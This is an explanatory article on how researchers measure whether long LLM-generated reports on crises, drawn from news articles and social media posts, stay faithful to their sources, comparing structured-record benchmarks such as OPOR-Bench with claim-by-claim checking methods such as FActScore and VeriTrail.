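# Measuring whether long AI reports on news and social media are faithful to their sources

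## What these reports are and what it means for one to be faithful

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn dozens of news articles and hundreds of social media posts about one event into a report with several sections. The event is usually a crisis, such as a flood, a factory explosion or a disease outbreak. People who read such a report want to act on it and have no time to check its sources, so they can easily miss an invented death toll. Researchers therefore test whether these reports are faithful, meaning that they contain only what the articles and posts support. The articles and posts that a model receives for one report are that report's *source collection*.

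Governments and companies use such reports to follow an event and the public reaction to it. Analysts have mostly written them by hand, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OPOR-Bench* that this takes so long that the people responsible often miss the best moment to respond. Aid agencies write a similar document, the situation report. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, describes it in *Situation Report (Sitrep)* as a short operational document on the needs, the response and the gaps in an emergency, for readers who include governments, donors and charities. Staff commonly compile the first one by hand within 24 hours of a crisis and update it daily, according to *Shared Task*, the web page of LT4CPR's research competition in automatic report writing. The task, set out in the call for entries, *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026), was to turn social media messages about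 a crisis into a report on the damage, the people affected, the response and the resources still needed.

Aid workers already use language models for related work. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Humanitarian AI January 2026 pulse survey research briefing note 1* (2026), gathering and synthesising information was among their top uses of AI. Institutions have moved more slowly. ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, piloted the use of AI to extract key figures, such as the number of people affected, from humanitarian reports. Staffing changes ended the pilot before the tool went into production. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* adds that the work raised hard questions about consistency and validation that had to be resolved before the tool could go into production.

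These reports draw on large collections of sources. In Yu and colleagues' data, the average event has 19 news articles and 400 posts from X (formerly Twitter), together more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The posts make up only slightly more than half of the text. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) used 47 to 143 documents per event, from aid organisations as well as news outlets.

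What comes out depends on the reader. The template of Yu and colleagues has five sections:

- a title with the event's name, type and date
- a summary of what happened, where, when and why, who took part and with what consequences
- a timeline that divides public attention into an early phase, a peak and a decline
- a section on opinion, with the topics, feelings and arguments of ordinary users and of official bodies
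- suggestions for the authorities or the company

Decostanzi and colleagues produce an executive summary followed by questions and answers, with citations that lead back to the original paragraphs.

Faithfulness applies to some of these sections more than others. A death toll in the summary can be checked against the source collection, but no document can confirm a suggestion that the government should hold daily briefings, because that is advice, which can only be good or bad. Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, where they consider their framework better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that offer new analysis.

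### Why many documents are harder than one

The central task is *information distillation*, which means picking the few facts that matter out of a large, repetitive and noisy collection of sources. Summarising a single news article requires much less of this, because a journalist has already chosen the facts, put them in order and settled on a single figure for details such as the death toll.

*GlobeSumm* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how often articles about one event contradict each other. The researchers collected news on 370 events in 26 languages and had three annotators compare 50 pairs of articles, each pair about the same event. The annotators found roughly 190 facts that appeared in both articles of a pair, 480 that appeared in only one, and 40 contradictions, or almost one per pair. An event with 19 articles has 171 possible pairs, although many of them would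 share the same contradiction. The annotators also missed some contradictions that GPT-4 found using the same definitions.

Some articles contradict each other only because they were published at different times. One article about floods in western Rwanda gave 109 deaths and a later one gave 129, and both were correct when published. Ye and colleagues instruct the model to keep the later figure and leave out the earlier one. This suits a short summary, but in a timeline it would hide that the toll rose. The problem is older than language models. *Summarizing Reports on Evolving Events; Part I* describes a system that looked for agreement and disagreement both between sources and within each source over time.

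Other contradictions can be resolved by converting currencies. For example, a Korean article and a Hungarian one reported the same German government grant to a sea rescue charity in won and in euros. When articles differ because their sources take opposite sides in a conflict, neither a conversion nor a later update will resolve the difference. In that case, Ye and colleagues want the summary to present both positions in neutral terms.

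Reports that draw on social media also have to deal with rumour. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) point out that early claims in a disaster are often fragmentary, exaggerated or contradictory. A summary that treats them all as equally plausible can mislead, but one that leaves out every unusual claim may miss a collapsed building that only one person has reported. Douglas and colleagues had a model compare each earthquake post with official estimates of the earthquake's impact at that location, then rate the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence from 0 to 100. They did not take the estimates as the truth, because damage on one street can differ from the estimate for the whole town.

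Opinion is the hardest part of a report to trace because it has to be aggregated from many posts. For example, no single post can support the sentence "most users blamed the power company". A checker would have to read and sort all the posts to find out what proportion blame the company. The sentence may also be right about the posts in the source collection but wrong about the public, most of whom posted nothing.

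### Faithfulness, accuracy and completeness

A report is *faithful* if its source collection supports everything in it. It is *factually accurate* if its claims are true, whether or not the source collection contains them. Its *completeness* is the share of the important information that it includes. A report can have any of these properties without the others.

A report can be faithful to its sources and still be false. One French article in the data of Ye and colleagues said Hurricane Otis came ashore with a force of 5 on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes. The storm was a category 5 hurricane. A model that received only this article and repeated the sentence would be faithful to its source but wrong about the world. The same is true of a model that repeats a false rumour from its source as fact. If the model instead attributes the claim, as in "one user claimed 40 deaths", the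 sentence is both faithful and accurate as long as a user did make the claim, even if the number is wrong.

Conversely, a statement can be true without being faithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but one model and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary both wrote "2016". The year is correct, but a reader couldn't confirm it from the article alone. A true statement can even contradict its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), water has a smell in the passage but is odorless in the summary.

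Completeness is independent of both faithfulness and accuracy. If the important facts about the Rwandan floods are the region, the cause and the 129 deaths, a report that includes all of these and an invented bridge collapse is complete but neither faithful nor accurate. A report that says only "There were floods in western Rwanda" is faithful and accurate but of little use, because it omits the cause and the deaths. Kumar (2026) warns in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* that a fluent report can seem complete because it mentions every topic a reader expects, yet lack the figures and sources that relief workers need.

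Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors treat the input text as "the fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same for them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still found several overlapping sets of terms in use. A score for "factual consistency" may therefore measure agreement with the documents or with the world, and readers have to check how the score was produced to know which.

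### Errors and how to count them

A *hallucination* is a statement that the source collection contradicts or does not support. Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. In the London example, one model wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, but as a likely rival candidate, so the error is intrinsic. Another model gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, an extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could infer from the source are not hallucinations.

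The correct "2016" is also a hallucination by this definition, and researchers have disagreed about whether that matters. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions because good writers draw on background knowledge, which may improve a summary. But a reader cannot tell a true addition from a false one without looking beyond the documents, and Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong. They studied summarisers from 2020, so the figure is little guide to current models, but readers still face the same difficulty.

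An *omission* is important information that the source collection contains and the report leaves out. If no article or post gives the number of damaged schools, leaving it out is not an omission, even if the official record has the number. Kumar separately measures *source availability*, the share of the facts in a reference that the source collection contains.

Two measures summarise these errors. *Precision* is the share of the report's statements that pass a check, and *recall* is the share of the expected information that the report contains:

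precision = statements in the report that pass ÷ all statements checked in the report

recall = expected facts found in the report ÷ all expected facts

Kumar applies precision and recall to numbers. Suppose a machine-written report contains ten figures, an official report from the same day contains twenty, and four figures appear in both. Precision is 4/10 and recall is 4/20. Invented figures lower precision, and omitted figures lower recall. A model can reach high precision by writing very little, so neither measure is enough alone. The scores also depend on what the report is checked against. Six of the ten figures in this example are missing from the official report, but Kumar calls such figures unverified because they may still be true.

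Researchers may compare a report with the source collection itself, a list of important facts, or a *structured reference*, which records the event in named fields such as start date, place, deaths and cause. Each field holds one short answer, so comparison is quick, but the record leaves out anything its fields don't cover. Checking reports by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's text by written criteria. Decostanzi and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen questions that GPT-4o had written, choosing a different model because a judge may favour its own output.

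### A flood as an example

An invented example helps show how the tests differ. A river floods a town. The source collection is two news articles and two posts, and someone has compiled a structured reference after the event. A language model writes the report after seeing only the articles and posts.

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| News article, first day | the date, the place, 7 dead |
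| News article, third day | 12 dead, a dam gate failed |
| First post | a claim of 40 dead |
| Second post | the shelter is full |
| Structured reference | the date, the place, 12 dead, the failure of the dam gate |
| Report | the correct date and place, 7 dead, the mayor resigned |

The mayor's resignation appears in no document. The report leaves out the dam gate, which is in both the third-day article and the structured reference, and the full shelter, which is only in a post.

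Researchers would test this report in one of three ways. Some compare it with the structured reference. Others split it into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to judge as a whole, and check whether the source collection supports each one. Others list *nuggets*, the important facts that a good report should contain, and count how many the report includes. Researchers who use these methods disagree about what counts as true when the record and the documents differ, whether longer inputs make reports less faithful, which errors the reports make, and how much to trust automatic checkers.

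## First view: compare the report with a structured record of the event

People who read a report on a crisis usually need to know what happened, where, when and why, and how many people died. A structured record holds these facts, so a checker can compare the report with it field by field without opening any news articles.

A checker that uses the record has much less text to read than one that uses the sources. In OPOR-Bench, the dataset that Yu and colleagues built for testing such reports, the average record is 471 tokens long, about one seventieth the length of the average source collection, which is about 32,500 tokens. Researchers also need to write each record only once. They can then use the same questions to score any number of reports on the event, from any number of models.

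Comparing the report with a record can reveal some omissions too. If a report on a flood never mentions the cause, checking each sentence against the articles may find no errors, but comparing the report with the record would show that the cause is missing. Researchers can also easily trace a low score to the field that brought it down.

The case for the method assumes that a few fields hold most of what readers will act on. This is plausible for the date, place and death toll of an earthquake, but less so for public anger at a power company, which doesn't fit into a field.

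### Basketball tables and fact triples

An early version of the method scored computer-written basketball reports. Every professional game produces a box score, a table of each player's points, rebounds and other statistics, and journalists write summaries of the same game. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush paired about 4,900 professional summaries with their tables and trained models to write a summary from a table. To score the results, they used a separate program that looked for names and numbers in the same sentence, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", predicted what each number measured, and compared the result with the table.

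About 71 percent of the facts that the program extracted from the best model's summaries matched the table, compared with 92 percent for the journalists' own summaries and 99 percent for a simple template that put statistics into fixed sentences. On BLEU, which measures how far a text's wording overlaps with a human version, the model scored about 14 and the template about 7, so a researcher who relied on BLEU would have picked the less accurate system. The extraction program was itself right only a little over 90 percent of the time, which probably explains most of the mismatches in the journalists' summaries.

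Wiseman and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring for texts whose main purpose is to summarise information. They collected about 10,900 summaries written by fans, and all their models did poorly on these. They suggest one likely reason is that fans often wrote about things that were not in the tables. Much of what people post about a disaster would not fit in a table either.

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, extended the idea to prose that comes without a table. They converted both the machine's text and a trusted text into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963), and scored the machine's text like this:

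factual accuracy = triples in the machine's text that match the trusted text ÷ triples in the machine's text whose subject and relation also occur in the trusted text

If the machine writes that Brad Pitt was born in 1961, its accuracy is 0. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, gives the same sentence 0.83, because five of its six words are correct.

The relations in these triples come from a fixed list. Earlier tools copied the relation from the sentence, so "was born in" and "is the birthplace of" produced triples that a program could not match. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey of such measures, describes the fixed list as a response to this problem. The named fields of an event record also let a program match facts that are worded differently.

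Goodrich and colleagues tested the measure on Wikipedia introductions in which they had swapped dates, places and people. The damaged texts would have scored about 31 percent on a perfect measure. They scored 97 percent on ROUGE-1 and 57 percent on one version of the new measure. The new measure had almost no advantage on 30 ordinary machine-written summaries. The researchers compared its scores there with human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The correlation was 0.453 for the same version and 0.435 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. Extracting facts therefore helped most when a text was fluent but its details were wrong.

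The formula's denominator excludes triples about things the trusted text doesn't mention. So if the machine adds an award that Pitt never won, and the trusted text doesn't mention awards, the score stays the same. Goodrich and colleagues chose this deliberately, because their program could not verify such a claim.

Researchers still compare extracted facts. *FactSim* (2026) uses GPT-4 to extract facts from opinion summaries and scores them by how similar they are, so a paraphrase can count as a match.

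### How Yu and colleagues built OPOR-Bench

OPOR-Bench applies the method to long reports on crises. Yu and colleagues released it in December 2025 and published a journal version in 2026. It covers 463 events between 2012 and 2025, and the researchers assembled it in five steps:

1. They kept 95 events from earlier collections of crisis posts and added 368 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and from Wikipedia's lists of disasters.
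2. They downloaded the news articles that each event's Wikipedia page cites and ranked them by how well they matched keywords for the event. This gave them 8,842 articles.
3. They collected 185,554 posts from X, covering the period from one week before each event to one month after it.
4. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, read each Wikipedia page and fill in the record.
5. They had six master's and doctoral students mark when public attention to each event began, peaked and declined.

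Wikipedia therefore supplied both the record and the list of news articles. Its editors cited these articles as sources, so the articles probably contain many of the facts in the record.

The students worked in pairs on the fifth step. Each student dated the phases independently, using a tool that plots the number of posts over time, and the pair then discussed every disagreement. A senior researcher settled the few that remained, and the team discarded any event that was still ambiguous.

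Of the 463 events, 208 are natural disasters and 255 are crises that people caused. Cyclones are the largest group, with 120 events, followed by traffic accidents with 87 and industrial accidents with 76. Only 26 events are floods. The events took place in 108 countries, but most of the text is in English.

### What the record contains

GPT-4o-mini is instructed to return a JSON object, a standard format in which each field has a name and a value. The fields cover time, location, impact, the type of event, the parties involved and the causes. Some contain smaller fields, such as time, which has the event's start date, its length in days and a sentence on how it developed.

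Suppose that the invented flood from the introduction began on 3 May 2025 in a town in Portugal. Without the fields for the type of event and the parties, its record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": {
    "development": "A river flooded a town after a dam gate failed.",
    "duration_days": null,
    "start_day": "2025-05-03"
  },
  "location": {
    "country": "Portugal",
    "spread": "one riverside town"
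  },
  "impact": {
    "fatalities": 12,
    "damage": null
  },
  "causes": "failure of a dam gate"
}
```

GPT-4o-mini must write "null" when the Wikipedia page doesn't contain the information. Null is different from zero, so a storm with null under fatalities may well have killed people. If a report puts flood damage at 2 million euros and the record has null for damage, the record can't confirm or refute the figure. The scoring guidelines call for certain details only "if specified in the source", but have no general rule for null fields.

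*DisasterInsight* (2026), a benchmark in which models write disaster reports from images of buildings, deals with the same problem explicitly. Its reference reports come from structured counts of the damage, which count all detected buildings separately from those whose condition is known, so that nobody reads a missing label as "no damage".

The students' work adds four dates to the record: the start of the early phase, the start of the peak, and the start and end of the decline. These dates describe public attention, so they can differ from the dates of the event. For example, a dam may fail on a Saturday, while the discussion peaks the following Tuesday, when the police arrest an engineer.

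### How the judge scores a report

An LLM judge gives each report 15 scores from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent). It works through the report in steps, choosing one of three tools for each part and stating its reasoning as it goes. One tool, the Fact-Checker, compares the report with the record and the phase dates, and produces seven of the 15 scores.

| Part of the report | Number of scores | What the judge compares it with |
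|---|---|---|
| Title | 1 | the record |
| Summary | 5 | the record |
| Timeline: dates of the phases | 1 | the students' four dates |
| Timeline: main developments | 1 | the posts |
| Opinion section | 3 | the posts |
| Suggestions | 4 | nothing outside the judge's own knowledge |

The record thus does not affect how the judge rates the developments in the timeline, the account of public opinion or the advice. A report could misrepresent what most users thought and still receive full marks from the Fact-Checker.

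The five scores for the summary cover the type of event, its time and place, the parties involved, the causes and the impact. Each has its own rubric, which describes what a summary must do to earn a given score. For time and place, a summary gets a 5 if it "clearly and accurately specifies" both. It gets a 3 if the information is incomplete or imprecise, a 2 if it is as vague as "recently" or "in a certain country", and a 1 if it "does not mention time or location, or provides completely incorrect information".

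A summary with no date or place therefore gets the same score as one with the wrong date and place. The rubrics for parties, causes and impact work the same way. This is reasonable for a grade of overall quality, but it makes the scores hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. A score of 1 for impact may mean that the model left out the consequences or that it invented them, which is more dangerous to a reader.

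To score 5, a title must include the event's official name and the main keywords, so that a reader knows at once which crisis the report is about. The score for the phase dates starts at 1 and rises by one point for each of the four dates the report gets right.

Yu and colleagues call the combined result "factual consistency" and describe it as a model's ability to stay faithful to its source material. However, the judge compares these parts with a record drawn from Wikipedia and with dates chosen by annotators, not with the articles and posts that the model received. The two comparisons can give different results when the record and the documents differ.

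### The flood report, field by field

The invented flood shows what a plain count of fields would find.

| Field | Record | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 3 May 2025 | 3 May 2025 | right |
| Place | the town | the town | right |
| Deaths | 12 | 7 | wrong |
| Cause | failure of a dam gate | not mentioned | missing |

The report gets two of the four fields right. The comparison reveals the missing cause and the outdated death toll, which is probably the most serious problem for someone deciding how much help to send.

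The comparison does not catch the mayor's invented resignation, because nothing in the record matches or contradicts it. If the model had invented three more events of this kind, the result would still be two out of four. The report also leaves out that the shelter was full, but this doesn't affect the result because the record doesn't mention the shelter.

Suppose a second report contains only the correct date and place. Like the first, it gets two of the four fields right, so both have a recall of 2/4. The first report has a precision of 2/3 because it filled in three fields and got two right, while the second has a precision of 2/2 because everything in it is true.

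An LLM judge with the OPOR-Bench rubrics would be less mechanical than this count. It would probably give the first report a 5 for time and place and a 1 for causes, and the score for impact would depend on how heavily it penalized the old death toll. It might also lower a score because of the resignation, though nothing in the record would justify that.

### What five models scored

Yu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote reports both all at once and section by section, and the figures below are averages of the two. GPT-4o was the judge. The last column is the mean of the title and summary scores alone.

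| Model | Title | Summary | Phase dates | Factual consistency | Without the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.37 | 3.65 | 1.28 | 3.10 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.33 | 3.60 | 1.25 | 3.06 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.27 | 3.56 | 1.23 | 3.02 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o | 4.19 | 3.47 | 1.31 | 2.99 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.20 | 3.35 | 1.19 | 2.91 | 3.77 |

A factual consistency of 3.10 for the best model looks mediocre. It would be easy to conclude that these models get many basic facts about a disaster wrong, but the way the figure is put together suggests otherwise. It fits a plain mean of the three scores to its left. For Gemini 2.5 Pro:

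(4.37 + 3.65 + 1.28) ÷ 3 = 3.10

The same calculation also gives the published figures for the other four models. A mean of all seven Fact-Checker scores would have given Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.41 instead. The phase dates therefore carry a third of the weight, as much as the five summary scores together. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score about 4.0, which is "good" on the scale Yu and colleagues use.

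The models did very badly on the phase dates, which are the turning points in public attention that the students had marked. Scores start at 1 and rise by one point for each correct date, so the average of 1.25 means that reports got an average of 0.25 dates right, or one date in sixteen. The date of the disaster itself counts towards the summary's score for time and place, which averaged 3.89, so the low score for phase dates doesn't reflect errors in dating the disaster.

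Under this weighting, getting the whole impact of an event wrong also lowers factual consistency less than missing a single phase date. Each of the five summary scores makes up one fifteenth of factual consistency, so if the score for impact fell from 5 to 1, factual consistency would drop by 0.27. Missing one phase date lowers it by 0.33. Someone who wants to know whether a model reports deaths correctly has to look at the individual scores, and even the score for impact combines deaths with economic damage and long-term effects.

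Averaged over the five models and both ways of writing, the summary scores were:

- type of event: 4.27
- time and place: 3.89
- impact: 3.49
- causes: 3.41
- parties involved: 2.56

The instructions may partly explain the low score for parties. A 5 requires the summary to list every significant party with its role. When the models wrote section by section, their instructions asked for a summary of 100 to 150 words covering the type of crisis, the place, the cause, the impact and the time, and didn't mention the parties. A model that followed these instructions could lose points without writing anything false.

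The models differ little, with only 0.24 points between the best and the worst even without the dates, and their order stays the same. The differences between events are more informative. Across all sections of the report, the models scored highest on industrial and traffic accidents and lowest on wildfires and floods. Yu and colleagues suspect that accidents are easier because they have clear causes and official investigations, whereas information about natural disasters is scattered and these events have no clear start or end. If so, a record with fixed fields also suits a train crash better than a wildfire that burns for weeks in several districts.

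The record also affects the overall ranking. The overall score is the mean of the five section scores. The record and phase dates determine the title and summary scores and half of the timeline score, which together make up half of the overall score. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 3.71 and Llama-3.3-70B ranked last with 3.52.

### Newer models and other records

These five models are now well behind the best available, and more recent evidence comes from related tests. One tests how well models fill in records, which determines how easily researchers can extend the method to new events. In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had ten models extract the type of hazard, the places and the dates from 171 documents about disasters, and compared the results with human annotations. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall),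 at 86.6 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 86.0 percent. A program without a language model scored 44.2 percent.

Most of the records contained at least one error, even though average scores were high. GPT-5 got all three fields right for 44 percent of the documents and GPT-5.4 for 38 percent. Both scored around 90 percent on hazards and years but only about 65 percent on places when the names had to match exactly. These documents are harder than the Wikipedia pages behind OPOR-Bench, because many are policy reports that mention several disasters in passing. The scoring was also lenient in one respect, because Andreozzi and colleagues pooled the facts from each document, so a model's score did not drop if it attached the date of one flood to another.

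*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that search the web and write a long article on a given subject. It compares their articles with 100 recent Wikipedia articles that Wikipedia's reviewers had rated as good. A model extracts a list of facts from each Wikipedia article rather than filling in fixed fields. For each fact, a checker then finds whether the ten most relevant statements in the system's article agree with it, contradict it or fail to cover it.

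Comparing reports with Wikipedia this way separates missing facts from wrong ones, which the OPOR-Bench rubrics combine. Google's research system with Gemini 3 Pro covered 28.8 percent of the Wikipedia facts, and 7.6 percent of its statements contradicted Wikipedia. An open-source system running on GPT-5 covered 21.0 percent of the facts, and 10.5 percent of its statements contradicted Wikipedia. Google's older version with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage, at 30.8 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from omitted facts. In an article on parasitic ants, all the systems included the general definitions, but none found the precise figures, such as the number of genes.

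These results don't transfer directly to reports on a fixed source collection, since the systems in this test had to find their own documents and a missing fact may mean that the search failed. The reference is also far more detailed than a crisis record, so low coverage is less alarming than it would be for a list of date, place, deaths and cause.

Kumar comes closest to testing 2026 models on crisis reports. Two DeepSeek models, released in July and August 2026, wrote daily situation reports from up to 400 posts about a disaster, and Kumar compared their reports with those that aid organisations had published on the same day. CrisisFACTS, a benchmark for daily crisis summaries, had also used official documents as a reference, in its case US incident forms for some of its earlier events.

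Kumar made the comparison in two ways. First, an LLM judge checked whether each report contained 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, displacement and funding, with half a point for partial coverage. On Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Second, a program compared the numbers in the reports. The machine reports contained 11.0 percent of the figures in the official reports on Idai, 5.4 percent for Hurricane Irma and 8.9 percent for Hurricane Maria. They did better on deaths, injuries and missing people, with 33.0, 52.1 and 12.5 percent.

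The contrast is a good reason to compare values and not just topics. But most of the missing figures never appeared in the posts, so leaving them out was not a model error.

Matching numbers by program can also pair figures that count different things, such as 12 deaths in one text and 12 shelters in the other. When Kumar examined 25 official figures that the program had found among the posts, only 4 of the matches referred to the same thing. A record that stores 12 under "fatalities" avoids this problem because the checker knows what the number has to mean.

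## Second view: check each claim against the documents the model was given

Anyone who reads the two articles and two posts in the flood example will find no mention of the mayor resigning, but a record with four fields can't be used to check this. Supporters of this kind of test argue that faithfulness is a relation between a report and its sources, so it can only be checked against those sources. Even an accurate record may contain facts that the model never saw.

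Checking against the documents also covers much more of the report. It can test every factual sentence, including those about shelters, resignations and apologies, which have no field in the record. It works on the first day of a crisis, before anyone has written a record. A checker who finds support for a death toll can also show readers the passage.

### How the check works

The approach goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked short biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia. About 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking such a sentence simply right or wrong misjudges part of it, and annotators often disagree about what counts as "partly right". Min and colleagues therefore split the sentences into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information.

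The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into atomic claims. "The river flooded the town on 3 May, killing seven, and its mayor resigned" contains claims about the place, the date, the deaths and the resignation. Each claim must make sense alone, so "its mayor" becomes "the mayor of the town".
2. Find the evidence for each claim. If the report has citations, the checker opens the cited passages. Otherwise the checker searches the source collection.
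3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Divide the number of claims with support by the number of claims.

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR3-Eval*, a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, use this formula for what they call factual accuracy:

FA(R) = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σ V(c, s)

R is the report, and C is the set of all pairs of a claim c and its source s in that report. V(c, s) is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. If a report has 40 pairs and the source supports the claim in 34 of them, the report scores 34/40, or 0.85. This score measures faithfulness, as the term is used here, because the sources come from a fixed collection and nobody checks whether the sources are accurate.

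Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks comes with a user's own files and a set of saved web pages, some of them outdated or misleading. On the largest collections of 512,000 tokens, scores ranged from 45.2 percent for a small Qwen model to 82.9 percent for GLM-4.6. GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8 percent, although its reports met 82.7 percent of the requirements in the instructions. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the gap shows why a report that follows the user's instructions still needs a separate check against its sources.

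Because the formula as written counts pairs of claims and citations, a claim without a citation can't lower the score, and a claim with three citations counts three times. The formula also counts a claim as unsupported if it needs several sources together. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. Supporting that sentence takes three texts, one mentioning the first purchase, one mentioning the second, and one describing the healthcare strategy.

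Most researchers have kept the basic score from FActScore but changed how claims are extracted and checked. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. SAFE checks each fact with a web search instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which suits reports that also contain opinions and advice. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify claims in roughly one pass, and DnDScore handles claims that lose their meaning outside their original sentence. VeriScore has become a common choice. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses it rather than FActScore or SAFE because it extracts more sensible claims and works on more topics, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

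SAFE and VeriScore check claims against the web, so they measure agreement with outside evidence. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to search the source collection instead. *CompareDR* (2026) measures the two separately by having its checker give each claim two verdicts. The first covers only whether the cited source supports the claim, while the second may use all the available evidence. The instructions forbid the checker from using additional sources to make up for a bad citation.

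Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography of 110 to 155 words checked. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that a long research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a single difficult one can take hours. Its annotators, however, had to search the scientific literature rather than a fixed set of documents. Language models usually do the checking, although they make errors too.

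### What humans found in humanitarian reports

The humanitarian reporting system of Decostanzi and colleagues provides some of the most relevant evidence, because people, not models, checked its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers from paragraphs that the system found in the documents, and the researchers drew ten at random for each of 13 crises. Thirteen annotators (12 according to the methods section) checked the 130 answers, which contained 983 claims with 1,146 citations.

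| What the annotators judged | Number judged | Full support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, against all their citations together | 983 | 76.4% | 5.9% |
| Individual citations | 1,146 | 76.3% | 5.9% |

Decostanzi and colleagues call the first row "citation recall" and the second "citation precision". Despite its name, citation recall doesn't measure completeness, since nobody counted what the answers left out. The paper's text gives the share of claims with full or partial support as 86.6 percent, but the figures in its table add up to 82.3 percent.

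It would be wrong to conclude that the system invented the remaining claims. The annotators compared each claim with its cited paragraphs only, so a true claim with the wrong citation failed even if another document in the collection supported it. The researchers' own analysis of the citations found several kinds of error:

- 5.1 percent were incorrect
- 4.5 percent were inferred, meaning that the claim followed only if the reader interpreted the sources or combined them
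- 4.3 percent were unnecessary
- 3.0 percent accompanied hallucinations, which no source supported at all

The paper also describes missing citations, where a statement has no explicit support in the retrieved documents, but doesn't give their share separately. An unnecessary citation wastes a reader's time but doesn't make the report less faithful, and an inferred claim may well be correct. The 3.0 percent share for inventions is the most worrying figure. It corresponds to about 34 citations, or one for every four answers, so a report with dozens of answers would probably contain several inventions.

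The results were similar for SmartBook, an earlier system that writes situation reports from news. Of 150 sampled claims, 84 percent had full or partial support. The five humanitarian experts who compared the systems in the study gave none of them particularly high marks for reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues think this reflects the strict standards of the field, where one unsupported citation can undermine trust in a whole report. An average of 80 or 90 percent may therefore be less useful to an aid agency than a list of the claims that failed.

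### Scattered and conflicting evidence

In the humanitarian study, annotators could use the citations to go straight to a few paragraphs. Without citations, a checker may have to search hundreds of posts for each claim, and can conclude that a claim has no support only after searching all of them. Even a sensible shortlist can miss the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson collected 1,479 articles on 148 news stories and had an AI system answer 20 questions using the full set. Annotators then checked 560 claims from the answers, starting with the nine or ten articles linked to the relevant story. For 13 percent of the claims, those articles were not enough and someone had to consult others.

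Systems often write long reports in stages, first summarising groups of documents and then summarising the summaries. VeriTrail works backwards through these stages to check each claim in the final report. A model selects relevant sentences from the summaries used in the last stage and gives a provisional verdict. It then does the same with the texts behind those summaries, until it reaches the original documents or repeatedly finds no support. If an intermediate summary supports the claim but the articles behind it don't, the system probably introduced the error when it wrote that summary. VeriTrail did somewhat better on the news claims than a simple search for similar passages, and it gives a person a short trail of sentences to read.

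Conflicts between documents are a deeper problem. Min and colleagues state that the FActScore formula assumes three things: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well. Crisis coverage often doesn't, because articles repeat each other and death tolls change from day to day.

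If one document supports a claim and another contradicts it, the score depends on a rule the researchers must choose. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage will accept the claim and miss the conflict. VeriTrail has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for claims on which the sources are ambiguous or conflicting and neither answer is clearly better. At least one of the methods that Metropolitansky and Larson compared gave this verdict to 8 percent of the news claims, and they excluded those claims from their main results. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing checkers, but a crisis analyst would want to see them. *FactCorrector* (2026) keeps more of the information by using a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it.

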